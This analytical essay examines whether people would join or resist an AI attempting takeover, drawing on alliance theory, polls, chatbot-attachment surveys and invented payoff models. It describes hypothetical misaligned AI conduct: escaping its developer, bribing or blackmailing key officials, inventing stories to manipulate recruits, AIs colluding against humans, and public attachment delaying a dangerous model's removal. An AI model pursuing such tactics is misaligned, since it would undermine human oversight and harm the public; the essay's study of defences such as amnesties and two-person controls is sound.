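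### Why bargaining with an AI could fail

Most disputes between states end without a war, because fighting destroys things that both sides could have shared. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent of what they are fighting over, each can expect 40 per cent from a war, so both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that this reason for peace may fail between humans and AIs.

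However, the two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks it has a 70 per cent chance and humans think they have a 60 per cent chance, they expect to get 56 and 48 per cent respectively from fighting. Those add up to 104 per cent, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because an AI's abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently. The same uncertainty could also divide people, since those who expected the AI to win would have a reason to join it or hide, while others would see a good chance of stopping it.

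A second problem is that a side growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, which also undermines a rising state's payments to its rivals. Suppose there are 100 units to divide now and another 100 later, that the winner of a war now takes both, and that war destroys a fifth of the value. Humans have a 70 per cent chance of winning today, so a war now is worth 112 units to them. Later they will have only a 10 per cent chance, so a war over the second 100 units will be worth 8. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units today, they could count on only 108 in total, so they would do better to fight now.

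Some compromises would change who is stronger. An agreement that let an AI improve itself would make it more powerful, and one that gave humans an off-switch would make the AI weaker. In either case, one side would give up some of its ability to enforce the rest of the deal.

A war with an AI could also be hard to limit once it began. States often stop at places that both sides recognise, such as a coastline, and they may spare each other's civilians because each has civilians to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may be in human cities.

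Goldstein recommends measuring better what AIs can do and limiting how fast they improve. He also suggests giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so they would have more to lose from a war. Mohseni answers that such rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the deal. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) makes a related point with a game in which humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Peace can last if each side expects the other to keep it, but not if the AI would gain by fighting anyway.

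All of this concerns AIs roughly as powerful as humans. Goldstein says that models of conflict do not apply to people stepping on ant-hills, and an AI as far ahead of humanity as people are of ants would not need to bargain.

### Humans and AIs on both sides

Goldstein's two-sided model leaves out alliances between some humans and some AIs. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. He expects AIs with goals of their own to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade within existing institutions. On this view, AIs would quarrel among themselves as people do, and a serious conflict would probably set some AIs and humans against other AIs and humans. Blaming misalignment for such a war would make little sense, since everyone involved would have different values from somebody else.

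People who have debated this with Barnett accept that a rogue AI would probably look for human allies, but reply that misalignment could still be the cause of the trouble. If an AI escaped from its developer and allied itself with North Korea, for example, the developer would have prevented this if it had been able to make its AI behave as intended. The AIs on the other side might be misaligned too, and might not much care who won.

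Barnett and his critics agree about who might fight whom and disagree mainly about why. Barnett's view implies that the best protection is institutions that keep the peace among people and AIs with different values, while his critics' view implies that it is technical work that stops an AI from escaping or wanting to.

People would probably join an AI more often if there were humans on both sides of the conflict. Few people would knowingly help an AI against humanity, but many might accept its help against a hostile country or, like the leaders in David's theory of omnibalancing, against rivals at home. Similarly, the people of Tlaxcala, in central Mexico, fought Hernán Cortés when he arrived in 1519, but then joined him against their old enemies, the Aztecs. Thousands of Tlaxcalan soldiers helped him take the Aztec capital in 1521. The Tlaxcalans received privileges that other peoples did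 not, but they came under Spanish rule.

AIs on opposing sides might still cooperate against all the humans. They could probably communicate with one another faster than with any person, and humans might be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. But any of them could inform on the others for a reward. Humans can also back their promises with courts and contracts, while AIs plotting to overthrow the law could not rely on it to enforce promises among themselves.

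### Which parts of the theory survive

Governments and large companies are enough like states for most of the theory to apply to them, because their choices can change the result.

Walt's conditions for bandwagoning (weakness, a lack of allies and a war that is nearly over) are the part of his theory that applies best to individuals, because none of them depends on being a state. Nearly every individual is weak, so his theory predicts less resistance from isolated people than from states. It predicts more resistance when people belong to an organisation that can protect them and make their efforts effective.

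The danger of trusting a stronger partner also applies to people and factions, and Christia's evidence suggests that it affects what armed groups do. But it deters them from joining the stronger side only while there is another side they could join. Schweller's argument that actors join for gain applies mainly to people who have something scarce to offer, and perhaps only for a few years.

Waltz's expectation that a balance will eventually return is the hardest part of his theory to apply to people and factions. It depends partly on repeated competition, in which states that respond badly suffer and others learn from them. After Napoleon's defeat, European governments had a century to prepare for the next attempt to dominate the continent. After an AI takeover, there might be nobody able to apply the lesson.

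## What do present attitudes show about whose side people would take?

Nobody has yet had to choose a side in an AI takeover, so the evidence about what people would do is indirect. Pollsters have asked about banning powerful AI and about letting it govern. Some users have fought to keep a favourite chatbot, and a few writers would welcome rule by AI. In the autumn of 2026, governments and AI researchers also had to decide how to respond to warnings about AI.

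Hardly any of these people were under threat, and people are bad at predicting what they will do under pressure. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. When Milgram described the experiment to 110 other people, all predicted they would refuse before the end.

### Support for halting superintelligence

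Most Americans say they want to stop or delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance at almost every mental task. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. The polling firm's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 30 per cent of the sample chose "never". Only 5 per cent wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible".

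The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but other pollsters have also found wide support for a ban. The level of support depends on the alternative they offer respondents. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. The ban in the poll would have stopped systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

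Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September Senator Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. The firm Data for Progress then asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published the results.

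| Choice offered | For the ban | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63 per cent | 17 per cent |
| A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Support or oppose the bill (Data for Progress) | 68 per cent | 25 per cent |

Many voters who would accept a ban evidently prefer safety standards when that is an option. Very few want no rules at all. In the June survey, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 per cent disagreed. Those who disagreed are not necessarily on an AI's side, since some may have distrusted whoever would control the switch.

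These polls show whether people would stop a dangerous AI from being built, which is easier than opposing one that already exists and happens earlier. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67 per cent thought that someone would develop superhuman AI, so at least 31 per cent of the sample must have opposed developing it under present conditions but expected it anyway. Unlike the people who joined fascism or communism because it seemed likely to win, these respondents still opposed what they expected, though telling a pollster so required no sacrifice.

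The people an AI would most want to recruit may be less wary. In the same survey, 52 per cent of AI workers supported "unrestricted development", as did 39 per cent of all technology workers. These groups were probably small. Their answers are also hard to interpret, because heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among the AI workers, so some must have supported both.

### Would people let an AI govern?

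Support for rule by AI looks high in one American poll of 1,496 likely voters under 40, conducted between 31 October and 2 November 2025 (Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2025).

| Power to be given to an advanced AI | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Control of most public policy decisions | 41 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Deciding what rights people and families have | 36 per cent | 56 per cent |
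| Control of the world's largest militaries | 35 per cent | 56 per cent |

The wording of the questions encouraged respondents to say yes. The first question began with a statement that many Americans are unhappy with their officials, followed by a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" if AI continued to improve. The question about armies gave the aim as "reducing the number of people who die from war", so a respondent could easily take it as a question about peace.

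People answer very differently when the questions are more concrete. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on a loan, a job application, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Since so few adults would let AI approve a loan, it seems unlikely that a third of young voters really want to give it control of the world's armies. Young people are more relaxed about AI, which may explain part of the gap. The rest is probably due to the first poll's questions, which invited people to compare an imaginary, improved AI with politicians they disliked.

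The same pattern appears outside the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, regularly surveys about a thousand people from many countries. According to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), 58 per cent of those surveyed trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* instead reports that 58 per cent trust chatbots more than their representatives. These claims differ, because under the first, the share who trust only the chatbot could be anywhere from 30 to 58 per cent.

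People seem willing to trust a chatbot's advice without wanting to obey it. In a later round with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6 per cent thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. But when asked how they would like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 per cent chose to have an AI decide for them. Only 8.4 per cent chose to have a human decide for them, which suggests that many people object to anyone doing so. About half wanted an AI to explain the issues while they decided for themselves. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

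The participants in that round were mostly young and came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) asked 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from a nationally representative sample the same questions in late 2024. The two groups differed on 82 per cent of the questions. For example, 57 per cent of the Prolific group supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, compared with 66 per cent of the representative group. The Prolific group also saw less risk in AI, so the global figures may overstate how comfortable people are with it.

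The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. An AI that turned against its developer might therefore start with more public goodwill than the developer. But people formed that trust while companies still controlled what the chatbots did.

All these questions are about an AI that people would appoint and could presumably dismiss, so the answers may not predict how people would respond to one that took power. Someone who would like an AI to write the budget might fight one that seized the treasury. It is just as possible that someone who tells a pollster AI should never make the rules would obey one that controlled his bank account.

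### Sympathy and attachment

People can also side with an AI because they care about it. In data from 2023, Pauketat and Manoli (2024) found that 38 per cent of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it. At least 7 per cent must have supported both. The two positions are compatible, since a person can think that nobody should create such a being and that it would deserve protection if someone did.

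By late 2024, 17 per cent of Pauketat and colleagues' representative sample believed that sentient AI already existed, and another 38 per cent were unsure. Someone who believes that an AI can suffer has a reason to object when its developer deletes it, even if the AI is dangerous. But they can sympathise with the AI's interest in not being deleted without wanting it to rule.

Users have already acted on behalf of a particular AI. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested online. Some said they had lost a friend, while others missed a tool that suited their writing or their work. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

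The protesters were customers complaining to a company, and they risked at most some time and the price of a subscription. GPT-4o was not trying to take power, so they did not have to weigh their attachment to it against anyone's safety. Still, they persuaded its developer to reverse the decision to withdraw the model. If a popular AI turned out to be dangerous, similar protests could delay its removal, even if the AI had done nothing to organise them.

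They were also loyal to GPT-4o in particular, and many of them disliked the more capable model that replaced it. An AI that had won people over as a gentle companion might likewise lose them if it changed its manner and began giving orders.

Attachment of this kind is fairly common, but strong attachment is not. According to Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet had used AI in the previous six months for social or emotional purposes, a broad category that includes amusement. Of 1,000 such users surveyed in May 2026, 31 per cent considered their chatbot a friend and 24 per cent would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it. The latter are about 6.5 per cent of adult internet users.

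Rainie and Husser (2026) show that 11 per cent of these users would rather talk to AI than to friends or family. The figure was 23 per cent among the least sociable and 4 per cent among the most sociable. These figures measure comfort and habit. Nobody asked the users whether they would break a law for their chatbot, hide it from its developer or help it against other people.

One respondent in the survey, who called ChatGPT "Bestie", feared what AI would do in the future and thought it best to "stay on its good side". Others have had the same idea. In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed more than 1,000 people, according to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* Government Technology's *How many people are polite to AI* reports that 67 per cent of American AI users were polite to it, and that 12 per cent of those, or about 8 per cent of all users, said they did it in case of a robot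 uprising. Some were surely joking, and saying "please" takes almost no effort. This is a very mild form of appeasement, so we can infer little from it about who would make real sacrifices for an AI's favour.

### Arguments for preferring AI control

People devoted to an AI may support it whatever its goals are. Others might help it because they share its goals or think it would run the world better than people do. This second group's support depends on what the AI is trying to achieve, so they could turn against it if they found they had misjudged it.

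Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), has argued that AIs will succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. Like Anne Morrow Lindbergh, he treats resistance to the future as futile, but he also thinks the succession would be good. Daniel Faggella, who writes about the future of intelligence, would accept only a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should gladly let it determine the future. He wants governments to restrain the race to build such systems until people know what would make one worthy, so he might oppose an AI that seized power before then.

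A different argument starts from distrust of people. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, compares an AI that seizes power with a person who uses AI to do so. Forethought considers AI takeover a serious risk, but it argues that today's AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. This is because developers reward models for behaving well, while evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel.

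The comparison has to be between the AIs and people who would actually seize power, and both are likely to be worse than average. A person who takes over the world is more likely than most to be ruthless, vengeful or sadistic. If an AI takes over, its training has failed in at least one important way. Forethought thinks the AI might have learned good values and failed only to learn to accept human control.

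Nobody knows the real numbers, but an invented example shows how much depends on this selection. Suppose that 90 per cent of AIs and 80 per cent of people have decent values, and that any decent AI or person has a 1 per cent chance of seizing power. A person with bad values has a 10 per cent chance, and an AI with bad values a 30 per cent chance. About 77 per cent of AI takeovers would then be by AIs with bad values, compared with 71 per cent of human takeovers by people with bad values, even though AIs were better on average. If a bad AI's chance were 15 per cent instead, about 63 per cent of AI takeovers would be by AIs with bad values, and an AI takeover would be less likely than a human one to put bad values in power.

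Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says only that it leans towards thinking AI takeover is less bad. It also warns that developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, so future models may be less pleasant than present ones.

The argument drew many replies in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One critic objected that AIs trained with rewards often learn goals their developers never intended, and that people might not recognise those goals. The critic also thought an AI much more likely than a human tyrant to cause human extinction, which would be permanent, while people living under a tyrant could still hope for something better. Another participant answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, whereas a dictator with capable AI would not need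 them and might replace most of humanity with machines he preferred.

The last point is a good one, but the critic's point about recovery seems stronger to anyone who is unsure what either ruler would do. In any case, the argument compares two disasters, so it could give someone a reason to help an AI defeat a would-be dictator, but not to prefer the AI to an elected government. Outsiders might also struggle to tell the two takeovers apart, because the dictator would be using AI too. A misaligned AI could exploit that by telling potential helpers that its human opponents were plotting to seize power.

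### What governments and researchers did in autumn 2026

Governments and AI company employees had more at stake than poll respondents, so their actions in response to the prospect of dangerous AI are better evidence than poll answers, though of a different kind.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that China said in its account that the countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that humans must always be involved in military decisions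 made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

If the two governments jointly limited what AI could control, they would be balancing against it externally. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would do some of that, but it would also reassure each country that the other's machines would not start a war by mistake. An incident channel could also reduce the fear of accidental war, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow has since 1963. The talks so far are best described as an effort to manage the two countries' rivalry. They could become the basis of an alliance against a misaligned AI, but neither country has announced that it will give up any capability.

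On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). The task force would be a form of internal balancing against AI if it could detect and stop dangerous systems, but if it mainly worked to keep America ahead of China, it would be balancing against a human rival.

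Trump's own statements suggest that he is more concerned about China than about AI. He accepted guardrails provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). Sanders's bill is more clearly directed against AI itself, because it would stop American companies from building superintelligence whatever China did. Two members of Congress have proposed the bill, but it is not yet government policy.

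Some researchers responded by leaving their companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging others to resign too. Resigning means giving up a high salary, so it is stronger evidence of conviction than an answer to a poll.

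Resigning can slow a company down by depriving it of skilled people, and those who leave can work on defences elsewhere. People who resign are resisting the companies' race more than any existing AI, and some of them were worried about human power. If Jonathan Richard Schwarz was balancing against anyone, it was the companies. Common Dreams quotes him as leaving Google DeepMind after seven years because of "severe concerns about the concentration of power these labs represent".

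Leaving could also backfire. If a company replaces its most cautious researchers with less cautious ones, it may build the same systems with fewer people who would notice or report a problem. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent, though he judged the risk from present models to be low. He and Coxon had similar fears but made opposite decisions about where to work, and neither decision meant siding with an AI.

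## What would push people to join a seemingly dominant AI, or to oppose it?

The choices of Coxon and Hubinger show that we cannot predict what someone will do from their fear of AI alone. People facing an AI that seemed likely to win would also have to consider what it offered, whether it would keep its promises, and what would happen to its helpers if it lost.

### When joining pays better than hiding

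The model and numbers here are invented to illustrate how these considerations fit together. In the model, a person can either help the AI or keep out of its way.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | The AI's chance of winning, as the person sees it | Varies |
| R | Reward the AI promises its helpers if it wins | 100 |
| r | Chance that it keeps the promise | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| H | Harm to bystanders, and to helpers it betrays, if it wins | 30 |
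| S | Punishment for helpers if it loses | 50 |
| B | Value of being a bystander if humans win | 20 |

If the AI wins, a helper gets R with probability r and otherwise suffers H, while a bystander suffers H for certain. If it loses, the helper suffers S and the bystander enjoys B. Joining pays better on average when

p > (S + B) / (S + B + r(R + H))

With these values, if r, the chance that the AI keeps its word, is 0.5, joining is worthwhile only when p, the chance that the AI wins, is above about 0.52. If r is only 0.1, p must be above about 0.84. If r is zero, joining is never worthwhile, even for someone certain that the AI will win.

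Expecting an AI to win gives people a reason to help it only if they also expect it to treat its helpers better than everyone else. An AI that would be kind to everybody gives people no selfish reason to join, because bystanders would get the same treatment without the risk. A frightening AI attracts helpers only if they believe helping will protect them.

The next table shows how the threshold moves when one value changes.

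| Change | Threshold if r = 0.5 | Threshold if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Victory would hurt bystanders much more (H = 200) | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Helpers have only half the chance of being caught (S = 25) | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| The person is miserable under human rule (B = −20) | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| The AI pays 30 in advance | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Payment in advance makes the biggest difference when people distrust the AI, because the helper keeps the money even if the AI breaks its promise. With an advance of 30, joining can be worthwhile even when r is zero, provided p is above 0.57. States have used this method too. Savic and Shirkey note that the Ottoman Empire ceded some of its land to Bulgaria to bring it into the First World War. Bulgaria was on the losing side but kept a small part of that land.

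### When opposing pays better than hiding

A person who resists is worse off now and may change the outcome only slightly. In the original example, a human victory is better for a bystander than an AI victory by B + H, or 50 units. If a bystander loses 5 units on average by resisting, resistance is worthwhile only if it raises the humans' chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. An engineer who can switch off the AI's main data centre might have that much influence, but almost nobody else would.

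Concern for other people can change the result. Suppose one person's resistance raises the humans' chance of winning by one in ten thousand, which is worth only 0.005 units to that person. Someone who also cares about a million others, each a thousandth as much as himself, would value it at about 5 units, enough to make resisting worthwhile. The same concern is also a reason not to join the AI, since helping it would harm those people.

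Hiding can also be dangerous. *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2007) challenges the assumption that people who stay out of an insurgency are fairly safe. Governments fighting guerrillas often attack whole areas, killing people who never took part. The paper also examines the Phoenix Program, an American-backed campaign in Vietnam that tried to identify and target individual members of the communist underground. Even there, it finds that staying out was nearly as risky as taking part. Some people may therefore join an insurgency to manage the danger they face.

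If hiding and resisting are equally dangerous, even a tiny chance of helping makes resistance worthwhile. An AI that hurt people indiscriminately could create resisters this way. An AI that used cameras, phone records and bank data to identify its opponents accurately could discourage resistance, because people who stayed out would be safer. Evidence from guerrilla wars may therefore overstate how much resistance a well-informed AI would provoke.

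### Visible momentum

A run of victories raises p, which makes people more likely to join and less likely to resist. *Until the Bitter End?* (Lehmann and Zhukov, 2017) found that soldiers in conventional battles of interstate wars from 1939 to 2011 were much more likely to surrender if others had recently done so, either in their own army or in another army fighting the same enemy. The effect remained after Lehmann and Zhukov accounted for military effectiveness and expected losses. They explain it as a problem of trust, since a soldier who expects his comrades to flee gains little by fighting on alone.

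This is good evidence that resistance can collapse quickly, but weaker evidence that people would join the winner. A soldier who surrenders usually goes to a prison camp rather than fighting for the other side. Momentum would also matter only after the AI had revealed itself, since people cannot see a hidden AI's successes.

Each surrender makes the next more likely, so preventing the first ones would matter most. Lehmann and Zhukov found that mass surrender was unlikely without a recent example. They also point out that radios let scattered soldiers coordinate either to fight or to give up. For a government facing a rising AI, publishing the AI's failures and showing that others were still resisting would be safer than suppressing news of people defecting to it. If the public caught the government lying, they might believe the AI's claims instead.

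The AI systems that people use for defence could also reach a tipping point. In Mohseni's model, AI monitors try to catch misaligned AIs, which grow faster because they leave nothing for people. Suppose well-behaved AIs leave people 20 per cent of their resources, and the monitors at first catch 80 per cent of misaligned AIs and take half the resources of each one they catch. If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, misaligned AIs die out while they make up less than half of it but take over once they make up more than half. Mohseni recommends using monitors from outside that population, which would remove this tipping point as long as they stayed reliable.

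### Allies who can help

Allies make resistance more likely to succeed and can protect the people who take part. Walt thought states without available allies were more likely to bandwagon, and Poland's part in the break-up of Czechoslovakia in 1938 is a good example. Two years earlier, according to Savic and Shirkey, Poland had declared its loyalty to France during the Rhineland crisis and waited for France to act. By 1938 it no longer expected France to fight.

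A lack of reliable allies had made Poland willing to profit at a neighbour's expense, but Poland resisted when Germany began demanding Polish territory in 1939. It still had little reason to trust its allies, since Britain had promised to defend it but then refused it a loan for rearmament.

The inference is strong for governments and companies, which also need to know whether others will support them. For individuals, the nearest equivalent to that support is an organisation that can hide them, pay them or defend them in court. Governments could agree in advance on who would disconnect which systems, and who would share computing power if one country lost control of its own. An employee who discovered a problem would need to be able to call someone outside the company who had the authority to act that day.

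### Discontent with the present order

People who are unhappy with their lives have less to lose if humans are defeated, so discontent lowers B and makes joining more attractive. Schweller's jackals had this motive, as did some people who thought fascism or communism would improve their position. But few of the many discontented people join violent movements, so discontent alone is a poor predictor.

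The Monkey Cage (2008) quotes research by Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein, who surveyed former fighters and non-combatants in Sierra Leone after its civil war. They found that people's social and economic position, what they stood to gain or lose by joining, and pressure from friends and neighbours could all matter in the same conflict. Pressure from friends might therefore keep a discontented person from joining an AI, or lead a contented one to join.

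Sharing the gains from AI widely would give more people something to lose if an AI took over. It would help less with people who mainly want status or power, since a larger income would not give them either. The danger from unhappy people also depends on what they have access to. One resentful administrator with access to an AI company's servers could help an AI more than a million angry people without that access, so companies have a practical reason to treat such employees well and take their complaints seriously.

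### A human rival they fear more

Some people might help an AI because they expect their human enemies to win otherwise. For them, a human victory could be worse than an AI's, and B would be negative. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, 2018) argues that right-wing nationalists in German-occupied France, who expected Germany to win the war, collaborated to suppress the French left. French elites widely supported collaboration and most other people passively accepted it, although France could have kept fighting in 1940 or abandoned Germany later.

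The French right considered itself patriotic, so patriotism did not reliably lead people to resist the Germans. The right's persecution of the left also helped create the resistance, because it gave the victims a reason to oppose both the right and the Germans. If one political party used an AI against another, the targeted party could likewise come to oppose the AI.

This condition perhaps has the best historical support. Mengistu, Lukashenko and the Tlaxcalans also turned to a dangerous outsider against enemies they feared more. Researchers chose these cases partly because the alliances were surprising, so the cases do not show how often such fears lead to an alliance. But the motive does not depend on having an army or a state, so it should apply to people facing an AI. Forethought's argument that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover could also make siding with an AI seem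 morally right.

Preventing people from joining a dominant AI would require reducing what they stand to lose to one another. Within a country, this means courts and constitutional limits that protect the losers of an election. Between countries, it means agreements that each side can verify, so that neither feels it has to give its AI more control to avoid defeat.

### How the AI treats its helpers

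People would learn about r partly from what had happened to earlier helpers. Similarly, Lehmann and Zhukov count harsh treatment in captivity among the drawbacks soldiers consider when deciding whether to surrender. Savic and Shirkey write that states judge an offer partly by whether the power making it has kept similar promises. An AI that rewarded its first helpers well should be able to recruit more people more easily.

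But good treatment early on is weak evidence of how the AI would act once it no longer needed recruits. Napoleon was generous to Bavaria in 1805 and deposed his Spanish allies three years later. Rewarding early helpers well would probably help an AI recruit, but the evidence for this is indirect, and people who relied on the AI's record could be badly mistaken.

The reward should also shrink as the AI gets closer to winning. Savic and Shirkey expect the smallest spoils from very weak challengers, which cannot deliver much, and from very strong ones, which do not need help. If the AI offered only 10 units and had a one in ten chance of delivering them, p would have to be above 0.95 for joining to be worthwhile.

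*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a reason to expect better treatment. It models a misaligned AI that wants what people produce and can either trade with them or steal from them. If the AI steals too much, people flee and its future income falls. People who cannot flee can still threaten to produce only enough to survive, which makes stealing unprofitable. A patient AI would then pay them in advance for goods it could have taken.

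This argument works only while human production is valuable to the AI, and Mohseni expects that value to fall. Even if the AI kept paying people, it might pay everyone who produced something, whether or not they had helped it win. That would make its victory less harmful without giving anyone a reason to help.

Governments have one advantage over the AI in making promises, because they can write rewards into law and courts can enforce them. Suppose a person the AI approached could report it and receive 30 units. With r at 0.5, joining would be better than reporting only if p were above 0.74, and with r at 0.1 it would never be better. This assumes that the AI could not punish the informer or make the money worthless after winning. A reward might also attract false reports, so investigators would need evidence before paying.

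Mohseni recommends binding AI systems to future terms while people can still halt the development of more powerful ones. If those terms protected everybody, bystanders would have less to fear and so less reason to become helpers. Nobody has shown how to make such terms hold against a much more capable AI.

### A way back

Many followers of rising powers later changed sides. Romania left its alliance with Germany in 1944, and Abdul Malik turned on the Taliban within days of joining them. In 1938 Poland's foreign minister, Józef Beck, was careful to keep open the option of fighting beside Britain and France. He waited until they had given in to Germany before sending Czechoslovakia his ultimatum over Teschen.

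The possibility of leaving makes helpers less reliable, but it can also encourage people to join. If the government promised to punish all former helpers lightly, reducing S from 50 to 10, the threshold in the original example would fall from 0.52 to 0.32. An amnesty limited to people who confess while the outcome is still uncertain would be safer, because those who waited until the AI had lost would still face the full punishment. The amnesty should also require people who confess to give up anything the AI had paid them, or they could take the money and then confess.

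Such an amnesty could be especially useful against blackmail. An AI might ask for a small favour, keep the evidence and then threaten to expose the helper unless he did more. Someone who could confess without going to prison would have much less reason to obey. The historical evidence is a more reliable guide to governments than to individuals, because Romania had an army to protect it when it changed sides, while a person might live under the AI's constant surveillance.

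### An official, a losing faction and a bystander

Three imagined cases show how people with the same information could choose differently. The people in all three think the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of keeping its promises.

| | S | B | R | H | p needed to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied official | 100 | 60 | 100 | 30 | 0.80 |
| Losing faction | 80 | −60 | 100 | 30 | 0.34 |
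| Frightened bystander | 50 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 0.72 |

The official runs the agency that can cut power to large data centres. He likes his life and would face a long prison sentence for treason, so he does not join. If he can raise the humans' chance of winning by five percentage points, resistance is worth 4.5 units to him even if he cares about nobody else. He will resist if he puts the risk to himself at less than that, and otherwise hide. But an advance of about 41 units would make him join, and he is the kind of person an AI would want to bribe. Requiring two officials to approve important decisions would make each of them less valuable to the AI.

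The faction has just lost a struggle for power, and its leaders expect their rivals to imprison them. Joining a losing AI would make their position only slightly worse, so they join. If a reliable agreement protected them from their rivals and raised B from −60 to zero, they would join only if p were above 0.67. The agreement would therefore keep them out without weakening the AI or making them more loyal.

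The bystander is the most afraid of the three. She has little to offer the AI, so at best she would escape harm and receive a small reward. She hides, as most French people did in 1940. If she saw the AI reliably protect its helpers, raising r to 0.9, the threshold would fall to 0.46 and she would join. If it harmed people at random, she might resist instead, especially if a nearby group offered her protection. The writer Primo Levi, whom Kalyvas and Kocher quote, recalled that people came to his small band of Italian partisans looking for a hiding place, a fire or a pair of shoes.

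### Would devotion or manipulation override calculation?

One objection is that people attached to an AI would not weigh risks and rewards. They might help it without reward, accept prison for it or refuse to believe it had done anything wrong. Threats and amnesties would have little effect on them. Surveys suggest that only a minority of users are strongly attached to a chatbot. But a more capable AI could be a much better companion, and it could look for lonely people who had access to things it needed.

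Rebel movements also begin with people who accept extraordinary risks. Kalyvas and Kocher note that most of the world's many would-be Che Guevaras fail because they cannot recruit enough followers. On this view, devotion may explain why the first helpers join, but whether a large movement follows depends more on what people stand to gain or lose by joining.

The comparison is less reassuring if an AI needs only a few people. Suppose that one employee in a thousand is devoted to it, and that any one of 200 employees can release it from its restrictions. The chance that at least one of the 200 is devoted is about 18 per cent. If the employees worked in 100 fixed pairs and both members of a pair had to agree to the release, the chance that both members of at least one pair were devoted would be about 0.01 per cent. This assumes that devotion is independent of who works together. An AI that could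 talk privately with both members of a pair, or influence who worked with whom, would have a better chance of being released.

Manipulation often works by changing people's calculations. An AI could raise p by exaggerating its strength, or raise r by inventing stories about grateful helpers. It could also tell each person that everyone else had already given in. Better information can counter such lies, particularly if people can check the AI's claims with colleagues they know. Attachment to the AI is harder to counter because it may persist after people learn the truth, so the most sensitive systems would need controls that work even if one trusted person wants to help the AI.
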